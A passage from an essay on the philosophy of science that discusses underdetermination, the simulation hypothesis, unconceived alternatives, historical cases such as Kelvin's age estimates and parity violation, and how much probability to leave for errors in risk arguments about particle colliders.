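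Chalmers's view of simulations is close to the identical rivals response. He holds that physics describes a structure, and that a perfect simulation has the same structure as an unsimulated world. Norton's argument explains why it is so easy to show that the two would look alike, since the program runs the same equations. But the simulation hypothesis is not just ordinary physics in different words, because it adds an outer world with a computer in it. Absolute velocity probably corresponds to nothing, whereas the simulators would know that their computer existed, just as an outsider could see the edge of Poincaré's disk. So the identical rivals response works for the physics inside a simulation, but not for whether anything exists outside it.

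Norton treats sceptical scenarios differently. He says Kukla's recipes use a theory to work out the predictions and then deny the theory for no good reason, which he calls "gratuitous impoverishment". One example is the claim that the Earth began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. Someone who believes this needs ordinary geology to predict which fossils there should be, and nothing in the rocks favours 4004 BC over 8008 BC or any other recent date. Norton concludes that fossils are strong evidence for an ancient Earth and no evidence for a recent one, and says the same of ordinary experience and brains in vats.

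The first half of this criticism is convincing, but "no evidence at all" goes too far. Norton acknowledges that, in a probabilistic account, observations can't shift belief between two hypotheses with the same observable consequences. If so, our good reasons for rejecting a recent creation must come from how improbable it was to begin with. If Chalmers is right, the criticism also applies poorly to a perfect simulation, because the program keeps the structure of physics.

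### Whether simplicity can decide

A physicist faced with two theories that predict the same things might choose the simpler one. Philosophers call simplicity, explanatory power, agreement with other theories and similar qualities *theoretical virtues*. Realists generally take them to be signs of truth. Van Fraassen thinks they give us reasons to use a theory, but not to believe it.

Tulodziecki argues that the virtues couldn't settle such cases in general even if they were signs of truth. Serious rivals all have some of them. One theory may explain more while the other fits better with established science, and nobody has a way to weigh these against each other. How well a theory does also depends on which other theories are available at the time. And some virtues are easy to achieve, since even "Everything is caused by fairies" is simple and unifies a great deal.

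One of her examples is the dispute over whether the continents move, which lasted about sixty years. Supporters of continental drift could explain why similar fossils and rocks turn up on different continents, and their view agreed with measurements of ancient magnetism in rocks. But they had no plausible mechanism, and their opponents' view agreed better with several other geological theories. Both sides could claim explanatory successes and agreement with other theories. They disagreed about which successes mattered, and they couldn't settle that by consulting a list of theoretical virtues.

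To establish their position, anti-realists would still have to show that *every* theory has a rival with virtues just as good. Tulodziecki concludes that philosophers have to examine the cases one at a time, because the virtues will decide between the rivals in only some of them.

A perfect simulation looks like an easy case for simplicity, because it contains everything in physics and a computer as well. Probability theory seems to confirm this. If T is our physics and S is the claim that someone is simulating us, then

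P(T and S) ≤ P(T)

But T by itself leaves open whether there is an outer world. The real rival to "T and S" is "T and not S", and the inequality doesn't determine which is more probable. To prefer the unsimulated world on grounds of simplicity, we also have to assume that worlds with less in them are more likely to exist. Many people find this assumption reasonable, but Bostrom would reply that most observers like us might still be in simulations.

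Tulodziecki thinks a virtue counts when it helps a science reach its goals, such as by solving a problem that scientists currently face. The hypothesis that we live in a perfect simulation doesn't help in this way, since it predicts nothing new and suggests no experiments. Physicists therefore have a good reason to ignore it in their research. This doesn't show that it is false, because on Tulodziecki's view a virtue can matter to science without being a sign of truth.

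### Theories nobody has thought of

Kitcher's demand to see the rival first assumes that we have no reason to expect one until somebody produces it. Stanford thinks that the history of science gives us such a reason. His argument doesn't need empirical equivalents. A rival can make different predictions from our theory and still be a problem today, provided that it fits the evidence collected *so far* about equally well. New evidence may break the tie later, but that is little comfort if the same thing happens with every theory we come to believe. Stanford's argument runs as follows:

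1. Throughout the history of science, in almost every field, scientists could think of only one or a few theories that the evidence supported well.
2. Later scientists usually found radically different theories that the earlier evidence had supported just as well.
3. So there are probably such alternatives to our present theories too, although we can't say what they are.

The better-known pessimistic induction is the argument that past theories turned out to be false, so ours are probably false too. Stanford argues instead that theorists are bad at thinking of all the serious possibilities, and that there is no obvious reason why physicists should have become good at it. His examples in mechanics run from Aristotle through Descartes and Newton to the present. The evidence people had for each theory also supported the theories that later replaced it.

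Stanford discusses a clear example from heredity in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the offspring. On this theory, children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies make the hereditary material. Francis Galton tested the idea by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, and found no effect on their young. In 1875 he suggested instead that hereditary material passes from one generation to the next, and that only some of it goes into building each body. Parents and children would then be alike because both grew from the same stock of material. Stanford argues that Darwin had never thought of this kind of explanation, although it accounted for family resemblance just as well.

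The two theories fitted the evidence equally well only if we set aside something Darwin counted as evidence. He believed that the effects of using or neglecting a part of the body could be inherited. Gemmules explain this inheritance easily, but Galton's theory doesn't.

Samuel Ruhmkorff replied in 2011 that individual scientists' failure to think of an alternative doesn't imply that the scientific community will fail too. He also argued that Stanford gives no good evidence that theories accepted now or in the future have plausible unconceived alternatives. Heredity gives this reply some support, because another scientist thought of Galton's explanation within seven years. Newton's theory of gravity supports Stanford, because more than two centuries passed before Einstein replaced it, even though many of the best mathematicians in Europe worked on it during that time. For much of that period,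 they lacked the geometry that Einstein needed.

There are far more physicists today, and they deliberately look for alternatives to the Core Theory. They have proposed new particles, extra dimensions and strings, but most of these proposals keep quantum mechanics, and most keep relativity at ordinary energies. Physicists have therefore searched one region of possible theories thoroughly and know much less about what lies outside it. This is close to Ruetsche's worry that the true theory may not be among those they consider. A shortcut simulation that uses a trick nobody has imagined would also lie outside the region they have searched. Here the sceptic doesn't have to produce a rival theory first, because past failures are already some reason to expect one.

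In a 2008 reply, Anjan Chakravartty concedes more to Stanford, agreeing that the argument is new, but thinks that realists who can answer the pessimistic induction can answer this argument in the same way. They should believe only the parts of a successful theory for which the evidence is strongest. An unconceived alternative would then do little harm if it kept those parts. A selective realist in 1868 might have believed that something material passes from parents to offspring through the reproductive cells, which is true, and suspended judgement about where it comes from. But Darwin would probably have counted the gemmules' journey from the rest of the body among the essential parts, because his explanation depended on it. Chakravartty's reply works only if scientists can identify the right parts before the rival appears.

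## What past discoveries overturned and what survived them

Realists who want to believe only the lasting parts of a theory need a way to recognise those parts in advance. The history of physics is the obvious place to look for one, but it contains several kinds of failure, and some of them left the theory itself unchanged.

### Kelvin's two ages

Kelvin calculated an age for the Sun and another for the Earth. Both were much too low, but for different reasons.

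In Kelvin's day, gravity was the only plausible source of the Sun's energy. Matter heats up as it falls together, and the Sun might have been giving off that heat ever since. A body of mass M and radius R releases roughly GM²/R, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. For the Sun this is about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for some 30 million years at its present brightness, or more if the Sun is very dense at the centre. Kelvin, then William Thomson, judged in an essay reprinted in his *Popular Lectures and Addresses* (1889) that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million.

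The Sun turned out to have another source of energy, the fusion of hydrogen into helium. Fusion releases about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, so if a tenth of the Sun's mass takes part, the supply lasts about ten billion years. Kelvin had allowed for an undiscovered source when he wrote that sunlight could not last many million years longer "unless sources now unknown to us" existed. He applied this reservation only to the Sun's future.

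For the Earth, Kelvin used the flow of heat through rock. *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862) starts from a planet that has just solidified at a uniform high temperature and then cools from the surface inwards. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. If the rock began T degrees hotter than the surface, and the temperature now rises by g degrees per metre, the age is

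t = T² / (πκg²)

where κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T to be about 3,900 °C and g to be about 36 °C per kilometre, which gives 98 million years. Because the measurements were poor, he allowed anything from 20 to 400 million, and later settled near the bottom of that range.

*Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) shows that Kelvin would have made almost the same error even if he had known about radioactive heat. This contradicts the usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, that he was wrong because he didn't know about it. Radioactivity supplies about half of the heat now leaving the Earth, but its sources are spread through the whole mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction brings up heat only from the top 100 kilometres or so, about 5 per cent of the mantle. If the radioactive elements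 were evenly spread, that layer would provide some 2.5 per cent of the heat at the surface, and allowing for this would raise Kelvin's age by only about 5 per cent. A more careful calculation with the real distribution also leaves the age almost unchanged.

Kelvin's real mistake was to assume that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. John Perry, his former assistant, pointed this out in print in 1895, eight years before anyone measured the heat from radioactive decay. Perry supposed instead that a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covers a slowly churning interior. Heat from the whole planet can then reach the surface, and the cold layer stops thickening. With Kelvin's starting temperature, the gradient in the lid begins at 3,900/50, or 78 °C per kilometre. It falls as the interior cools, on a timescale of RL/(3κ), or about 2.8 billion years, where R is the Earth's radius,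 L is the thickness of the lid and κ is the thermal diffusivity. The gradient therefore takes roughly two billion years to reach 36 °C per kilometre. Perry himself estimated an age of up to two or three billion years.

Kelvin ruled out a churning interior because the tides showed that the Earth is about as rigid as steel. Perry replied that a material can be rigid for a day and still flow over a billion years, as cobbler's wax flows over months. Kelvin himself used cobbler's wax in demonstrations to show how the ether might be stiff enough to carry light and yet let planets through. His published reply, in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, was that rock doesn't conduct heat better when it is hot, which addressed one of Perry's suggestions but not convection in the interior.

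Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, points out that Kelvin could have got a roughly correct age by dividing the Earth's total heat by the rate at which it loses heat, which gives around 10 billion years. Few people questioned Kelvin's lower figure. According to Stacey (2000), in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited*, it would have carried little weight if calculations of the Sun's age hadn't given about the same result. The two calculations seemed to confirm each other, but the one for the Sun left out a source of energy and the one for the Earth left out a way for heat to move.

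The physics of the Sun was therefore accurate but incomplete. For the Earth, the equation of heat conduction was correct and complete, and physicists still use it, but Kelvin's picture of the interior was inaccurate. That was a model error like the one at Castle Bravo, so the Sun is the better precedent for an unknown principle.

### A planet found and a planet missing

When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravity was wrong. In the 1820s, Friedrich Bessel suggested that gravity might act differently on different bodies, but experiments had ruled this out by the 1840s, as Lahav and Massimi (2014) recount in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*. Le Verrier and Adams kept the law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's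 position. The rest of the prediction was less accurate. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), Le Verrier expected a planet of about 36 Earth masses and Adams one of about 50, while Neptune has 17.

Mercury's problem was smaller. The point where it passes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly round the sky. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, list the causes, in arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree):

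| Cause | Arcseconds a century |
|---|---|
| The slow turning of the Earth's own axis | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| Pull of the other planets | 10.0 |
| Total expected from Newton's theory | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Unexplained | 42.6, give or take 0.9 |

In 1859 Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit was turning 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted, and in 1882 Simon Newcomb raised the excess to 43. At that rate the orbit would take three million years to make one extra turn. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it.

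The astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. If gravity weakened as 1/rⁿ with n = 2.00000016, Mercury's orbit would come out right. But this law turns every planet's orbit by the same angle on each circuit, whatever its distance from the Sun. The Earth's perihelion would then gain about 10 arcseconds a century, where Einstein's theory gives about 4, and the results for other planets were wrong too. In general relativity the extra angle per circuit is

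Δφ = 6πGM / (c²p)

where M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light and p a length that depends on the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury p is 55 million kilometres, which gives 0.10 arcseconds per circuit. Mercury makes 415 circuits in a century, so the total is 43.

Newton's theory turned out to be slightly inaccurate for Mercury's orbit, and it is no longer considered fundamental because Einstein replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of spacetime. But the 531 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession caused by the pull of the other planets are still a Newtonian result, and without that result nobody would have known that another 43 were unexplained.

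### What a failed prediction refutes

Astronomers responded to both anomalies in the same way, and it worked only once. Pierre Duhem had explained why this can happen. A theory T predicts an observation O only with the help of other assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on, such as the number of planets or the reliability of a telescope. If O fails to occur, then

not (T and A₁ and A₂ and …)

and logic doesn't show which of them is false. Philosophers call this *holist underdetermination*, because evidence tests a whole group of beliefs together.

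Duhem concluded that no single experiment can decide between two theories. His example was Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in water and in air. Newton's particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water, while the wave theory predicted that it would travel more slowly. Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and many physicists concluded that light is not made of particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted Newton's optics as a whole, including its assumptions about how matter acts on light, but not the bare idea that light is made of particles. His caution was justified, because physicists have since accepted photons, which obey quite different rules from Newton's particles.

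W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. If you fail to see the brick houses you expected on Elm Street, you might decide that there are none, that you are on another street or that you are hallucinating. Quine thought that you could keep any belief by changing enough others, and that even logic was open to revision. He added that in practice people prefer the smallest change that will do. Laudan objects that some writers move from the weak claim that you *can* keep any belief to the much stronger claim that evidence never makes it unreasonable to do so.

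Duhem relied on scientists' "good sense" to decide which assumption to blame. Probabilities help explain how that judgement can work. Suppose an astronomer in 1859 gives a 1 per cent chance that Newton's law is slightly wrong and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that an unseen planet, Vulcan, orbits near the Sun. She then learns from Mercury's orbit that at least one of these is true. Her credence in a faulty law should rise to about 9 per cent, and in the planet to about 92 per cent, so she is right to look for the planet. If a search that would find it 95 times out of 100 finds nothing, her credence in a faulty law should jump to about 65 per cent, so it is also reasonable to give up the search. Logic can't provide the 1 per cent and 10 per cent she started with.

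Physicists often face such choices. In the 1930s beta decay seemed to violate a conservation law, and Wolfgang Pauli saved the law by proposing the neutrino, which experimenters detected in 1956. Lahav and Massimi see a similar choice in cosmology, where stars far from the centres of galaxies move faster than the gravity of visible matter can explain. The cause could be unseen dark matter, just as the unseen planet Neptune was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, or physicists may need a new law of gravity, as they did to explain Mercury's orbit.

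### Left and right

Physicists had accepted since 1925 that the mirror image of any physical process is equally possible, a principle called parity conservation. In the 1950s they found what looked like two particles with the same mass and lifetime, one of which decayed into two pions and the other into three. If parity was conserved, they had to be different particles. Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, suggested that they were the same particle and that the weak force, which causes such decays, violates parity. They found that experiments supported parity conservation very well for the strong and electromagnetic forces, but that for the weak force it was "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

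This was surprising, because physicists had studied beta decay, a weak process, for decades. The reason lies in the equations. In simplified form, the usual interactions have a strength C, and interactions that violate parity have a strength C′. The results of all the main experiments depended on

C² + C′²

Setting C = 1 and C′ = 0 gives the same sum as setting both to 0.71. Only the product CC′ distinguishes the two cases, and it shows up only in certain comparisons, such as one nobody had made between the direction in which an electron leaves and the direction of the nucleus's spin.

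If a nucleus spins like a top above a mirror on the floor, its reflection spins the same way, but an electron that leaves upwards leaves downwards in the mirror. If parity holds, equal numbers of electrons must therefore leave in each direction. Wu, Ambler and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (1957). They cooled radioactive cobalt to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up most of the nuclei, and counted the electrons. More than twice as many left directly against the spin as directly along it. The difference disappeared within minutes, as the sample warmed up and the nuclei lost their alignment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the asymmetry was at least about 0.7, and it turned out to be the maximum possible.

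NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics* reports that Pauli, who had once saved a conservation law, responded to news of the cobalt experiment with "That's total nonsense," and then, "it must be repeated!" A second group had already found a large asymmetry in muon decay, using entirely different apparatus. Anyone who attributed the cobalt result to a stray magnetic field in the crystal would have needed a separate explanation for the muons.

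The old theory of beta decay was inaccurate about something nobody had measured, and incomplete because it left out the interactions that violate parity. The earlier calculations of energies and decay rates remained correct because they did not depend on how the total was divided between C and C′. This is an awkward precedent for Carroll, because Wu's group measured electrons with energies of around 10⁵ eV, thousands of times below the top of the everyday regime. A warning that physics might fail at high energies would not have helped. But quantum mechanics, relativity and locality all survived, and the new interactions fitted easily into quantum field theory.

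### Neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported a result that would have overturned relativity. Neutrinos seemed to travel the 730 kilometres from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy 60 nanoseconds faster than light, which would need 2.4 milliseconds. SpaceRef's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos from CERN to Gran Sasso* carried the announcement, which put the excess speed at 20 parts per million, based on more than 15,000 neutrinos, and called for independent measurements.

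Observations from 1987 already gave reason to doubt OPERA's result. Neutrinos from an exploding star some 168,000 light years away had reached the Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Their energies were much lower than those of OPERA's neutrinos, so this evidence wasn't decisive, but anyone defending the result had to suppose that only high-energy neutrinos travel that fast.

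Timing many neutrinos didn't remove the error, because every measurement relied on the same clock, and averaging doesn't reduce a shared error. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reported that the team had identified two possible faults in February 2012. A badly set oscillator would have made the neutrinos look too slow, and a faulty optical fibre connection would have made them look too fast. At the end of March, the physicist Matt Strassler (2012) passed on an OPERA scientist's remarks in the Italian press, which seemed to confirm that the fibre connection caused most of the 60-nanosecond discrepancy. That June, CERN (2012) announced that OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso had all measured speeds consistent with that of light.

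Physics lost nothing in any of the three senses. The false assumption was that a particular cable was working, which was not part of any physical theory. A physicist who blamed the equipment from the start would have been right, but the same instinct would have been wrong about parity in 1957, as Pauli's first reaction was.

### Successful theories that were false

Laudan, who defended science against underdetermination, was also one of the leading critics of realism. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he listed theories that had once been successful and whose central objects, in our view, don't exist. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, the heat fluid called caloric, and the ether. He thought that for every successful past theory whose objects we still believe in, one could find half a dozen like these. The *pessimistic induction* draws the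 moral:

1. Many past theories were successful.
2. Most of them were badly wrong about what exists.
3. So the success of our own theories is poor evidence that they are right about what exists.

Realists often reply that Laudan's list includes theories that were never very successful. Doctors who believed in the four humours cured few people, and their theory predicted nothing surprising. Realists would count only developed theories that made successful new predictions, which removes most of Laudan's examples but not all of them. One that remains is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which described light as vibrations of the ether, a substance physicists later rejected. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that if the theory was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk. He meant this as an objection, but an experiment showed that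 the spot was there.

In 2001 the philosopher Peter Lewis raised a statistical objection. Suppose past scientists proposed 1,000 theories, of which 10 were true, and that 90 per cent of true theories succeed but only 5 per cent of false ones do. Then 9 true theories and about 50 false ones succeeded, so most successful theories were false even though success was excellent evidence of truth. If half of today's theories are true and the success rates are the same, about 95 per cent of today's successful theories are true. The objection shows that Laudan's list can't establish the third step by itself. It doesn't help realists much beyond that, because nobody knows whether the share of true theories has risen from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

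Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested in 1982 that the ether still exists under another name, because "ether" had always referred to whatever carries light, which we now call the electromagnetic field. But if a word refers to whatever produces the effects a theory is meant to explain, the theory can hardly fail to be about something real, however wrong its description. Nineteenth-century physicists thought of the ether as a mechanical substance with a state of rest, and nothing of that kind exists.

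### Fresnel's equations

John Worrall argued in *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989) that Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects survived when physicists abandoned the ether.

Suppose a light wave of amplitude 1 passes from a material with refractive index n₁ into one with index n₂. It meets the surface at an angle i and continues at an angle r, both measured from the perpendicular. Call the amplitude of the reflected wave R and that of the transmitted wave X. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, Fresnel's reasoning in the 1820s comes down to two conditions:

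1 + R = X

n₁ cos i (1 − R²) = n₂ cos r X²

To Fresnel, the first meant that the ether doesn't slip at the boundary, so it moves by the same amount on both sides. The second meant that the vibrations carry away as much energy as they bring. With the ordinary law of refraction, n₁ sin i = n₂ sin r, these conditions give

R = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

When light in air strikes glass with an index of 1.5 at 45 degrees, R is −0.30. The fraction of energy reflected is R², so the glass reflects 9 per cent of this light.

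In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. The first condition now means that the electric field along the surface is the same on both sides. Dividing the second condition by the first gives

n₁ cos i (1 − R) = n₂ cos r X

which means the same for the magnetic field. The formula for R follows exactly as before, and the 9 per cent doesn't change. Fresnel was wrong about what was vibrating and right about how the amplitudes depend on one another.

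Worrall took this as support for structural realism. On that view, the success of Fresnel's theory is no miracle, because its equations were correct. Laudan's examples are also much weaker objections to realism on that view, because the ether belonged to the part of the theory we should not have believed.

One objection is that this case is unusually tidy. Einstein's equations look very different from Newton's law of gravity and don't contain it, but they approximate it where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. Worrall acknowledged this and required only that the old equations reappear as a limiting case of the new ones. Newton's law meets this requirement, but it is less clear what a limiting case preserves. Newton's instantaneous pull between two bodies is itself a relation, and it has no exact counterpart in curved spacetime.

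Stathis Psillos argued that structure and nature can't be separated as cleanly as Worrall needs. No one can derive predictions from an equation without saying what its symbols stand for. Fresnel also needed to assume that light carries energy and that its vibrations are at right angles to the ray. Those claims about what light is like survived too, so a realist has no reason to believe only the equations. Someone who believes only in pure structure also faces Newman's objection that almost anything can be made to satisfy it.

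The parity experiment is a harder case for Worrall than either of these. Mirror symmetry is a purely structural claim, since it concerns only the form of the laws and not what matter is made of. It failed completely, yet physicists kept electrons, nuclei and neutrinos. Kelvin's Sun doesn't fit Worrall's pattern either, because physicists kept both the equations and the matter and added a source of energy. Of the cases above, only Fresnel's ether and Newton's gravity clearly show physicists keeping equations after giving up the things those equations were supposed to describe.

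A more modest rule fits all of them. The predictions that people had checked survived, to the precision of those checks. The claims that failed went beyond what had been tested, to an unmeasured direction of emission, an unseen interior or an unknown store of energy. This rule is less than Worrall hoped for, because it doesn't identify a *kind* of claim that is safe. But physicists can apply it without waiting for the next theory. They can ask, as Lee and Yang did, which experiments would have come out differently if a principle were false.

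### If the next discovery were a simulation

If physicists learned from a convincing message that our world is a perfect simulation, every equation would survive unchanged, whereas Newton's survived only as approximations. In this respect the discovery would resemble the move from Fresnel to Maxwell, which kept Fresnel's equations for light but reinterpreted them as describing the electromagnetic field. Physicists would now reinterpret their equations as describing bits.

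If we discovered that we live in a simulation, electrons might turn out not to exist, like the ether. That depends on how much of a thing's description has to be right for the thing to exist. Chalmers's view that photons are whatever plays the photon role resembles Hardin and Rosenberg's view of the ether. Both views need a limit on how much of the description can be wrong, or phlogiston would exist too. The ether turned out not to exist because being a mechanical substance was central to what physicists meant by it. If Chalmers is right that being fundamental isn't as essential to a particle, electrons would still exist in a simulation.

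If physicists instead discovered the simulation through an error in its program, the equations would be only approximately right. A grid in space would change them at the highest energies, much as general relativity changed Newton's law near the Sun. If the simulation's operators had been intervening, the equations could be right whenever they did not, but physics would be incomplete, as it was when Kelvin estimated the Sun's age. The first evidence of either would be an unexpected instrument reading, and most physicists would check the equipment first, because OPERA's apparent faster-than-light neutrinos were traced mainly to a loose cable.

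Einstein's theory had to agree with Newton's wherever Newton's had passed its tests, because both described the same planets. The discovery that our world is a simulation would differ from past revolutions like this one, because the physics of the outer world running it would not have to agree with ours. A computer can run laws very different from those that govern its own circuits, so our equations need not be a limiting case of the outer world's under any conditions. Physicists could keep everything they knew about how our world behaves, but would have to start almost from nothing in studying the outer world.

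## How much probability to leave for an error nobody has identified

Most discoveries that overturned earlier physics were surprises, so nobody can predict the next one by listing the known weaknesses of the Core Theory. A careful person can still leave some probability for an error nobody has identified. How much they leave matters most when physicists calculate that something is almost impossible.

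### When the argument may be unsound

An expert's figure for the risk of a disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To allow for the possibility that it isn't, Ord and colleagues use a standard rule of probability. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The expert has estimated only P(X | A). Suppose this is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster would have a 1 per cent chance if it did. Then

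P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is ten thousand times the expert's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so refining the calculation from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make no practical difference. (Ord and colleagues' own example uses one in a thousand for both of the unknown numbers and arrives at about one in a million.)

Ord and colleagues use journal retractions to estimate how often arguments contain serious flaws. In a large biomedical database, the raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model gave a rate of between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit, because a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing. For arithmetic errors, they cite hospitals, where staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them.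 They suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk experts.

These rates apply better to a single safety report than to the Core Theory. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones, and thousands of separate experiments support the Core Theory. However, the record of overturned theories is a better guide than retractions to the chance of an error in an assumption that all those experiments share, although nobody knows how to turn that record into a reliable rate.

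### The colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One feared cause was strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists used the rate of natural collisions between cosmic rays to calculate that the danger was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in the whole argument was 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

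The reasoning did contain a flaw. Part of the case for safety was that the Earth had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. They corrected for this and got an upper limit on the risk of 10⁻¹² per year, which was even lower than the first report had claimed. By then the collider had been running for five years with the faulty argument as part of its safety case.

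The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might make black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments. First, such black holes should evaporate at once. Second, black holes made by cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth, so if the collider's didn't evaporate, they could threaten it only by shedding their electric charge, which they should also be unable to do. Third, if they could shed it, any that grew fast enough to be dangerous would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails. If the three were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A false assumption common to all three would make this multiplication invalid, which is why radical model error is harder to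 guard against than ordinary mistakes.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach but didn't think it settled the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, P(X | not A) × P(not A) must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. A much smaller figure may be reasonable, since most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the Earth any more fragile, but choosing one requires a judgement about unknown physics, which no calculation within known physics can replace. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. That may be a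 fair estimate of P(X | A), but no human argument is reliable enough to make it an estimate of P(X). The collider has since run for years without incident, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, survivors would have observed this even if the risk had been high.

### The catch-all hypothesis

When A is a scientific theory, "not A" includes every theory incompatible with A. Some of these are known rivals. The rest fall under the *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the theories proposed so far is true.

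Suppose a physicist gives her theory a probability of 0.9 before an experiment. She leaves 0.099 for unspecified rivals that might have predicted something else, and 0.001 for rivals that make exactly the same predictions as her theory, such as a perfect simulation. The result matches her theory's prediction. To update her probabilities, she multiplies each one by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then divides by the total, which is 0.902.

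| Hypothesis | Before | Chance it gave the result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory | 0.9 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Unspecified rivals | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Exact mimics | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The rivals have lost nearly all their probability, while the theory is still 900 times as probable as the mimics. More experiments can't change that ratio, so the theory's probability will never exceed 900/901, or about 0.9989, however many tests it passes.

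The least secure number in the table is the 0.01, because it is an average over theories that nobody has written down. Perhaps every rival gave the result a 1 per cent chance, or perhaps a hundredth of the rivals, weighted by probability, predicted it with certainty and the others ruled it out. Both cases produce the same table, but the next experiment may affect the rivals differently. In the first case, passing a similar test should reduce the rivals' probability by about another factor of a hundred. In the second, every remaining rival predicted the same result as the theory and may well do so again. These remaining rivals are Stanford's unconceived alternatives, and the physicist can't tell from one experiment how many there are.

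Statisticians have long argued about this. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Dennis Lindley proposed setting aside a probability ε for hypotheses nobody had stated and calculating with the rest. George Barnard replied that this probability could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance", since mathematicians use ε for small quantities.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept that nobody can put a value on the prior of the catch-all or on the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. They write both as symbols and show that these cancel when one compares two stated theories. Their example is a food inspector who thinks that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five appear infected.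 The chance of that was 10⁻¹⁰ in a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ in a careless one. If she first thought the two kinds of kitchen equally probable, a careless one is now 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, whatever probability she left for the catch-all.

This still doesn't show that the kitchen is careless. The inspector now realises that her test strips may have been contaminated, in which case they would have shown an infection in anything. If contamination deserved a probability of only one in a thousand beforehand, it is now about 86 per cent likely. A theory can therefore be favoured over its only stated competitor by a factor of millions and still be false.

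When somebody thinks of a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn take its probability out of the catch-all and keep the ratios between the old theories' probabilities. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off", and worried that it would give each new theory a smaller share than the last. Under the usual Bayesian rules, someone who gives the true hypothesis some probability at the start will come to believe it with enough data. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method lacks this guarantee, and offers a version that restores some of it.

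Samuel Ruhmkorff, one of Stanford's critics, works out what Stanford's argument would imply for the catch-all in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. If evidence eliminates every stated competitor of a theory T but doesn't count against the catch-all, the probability of T rises to at most

P(T) / (P(T) + P(catch-all))

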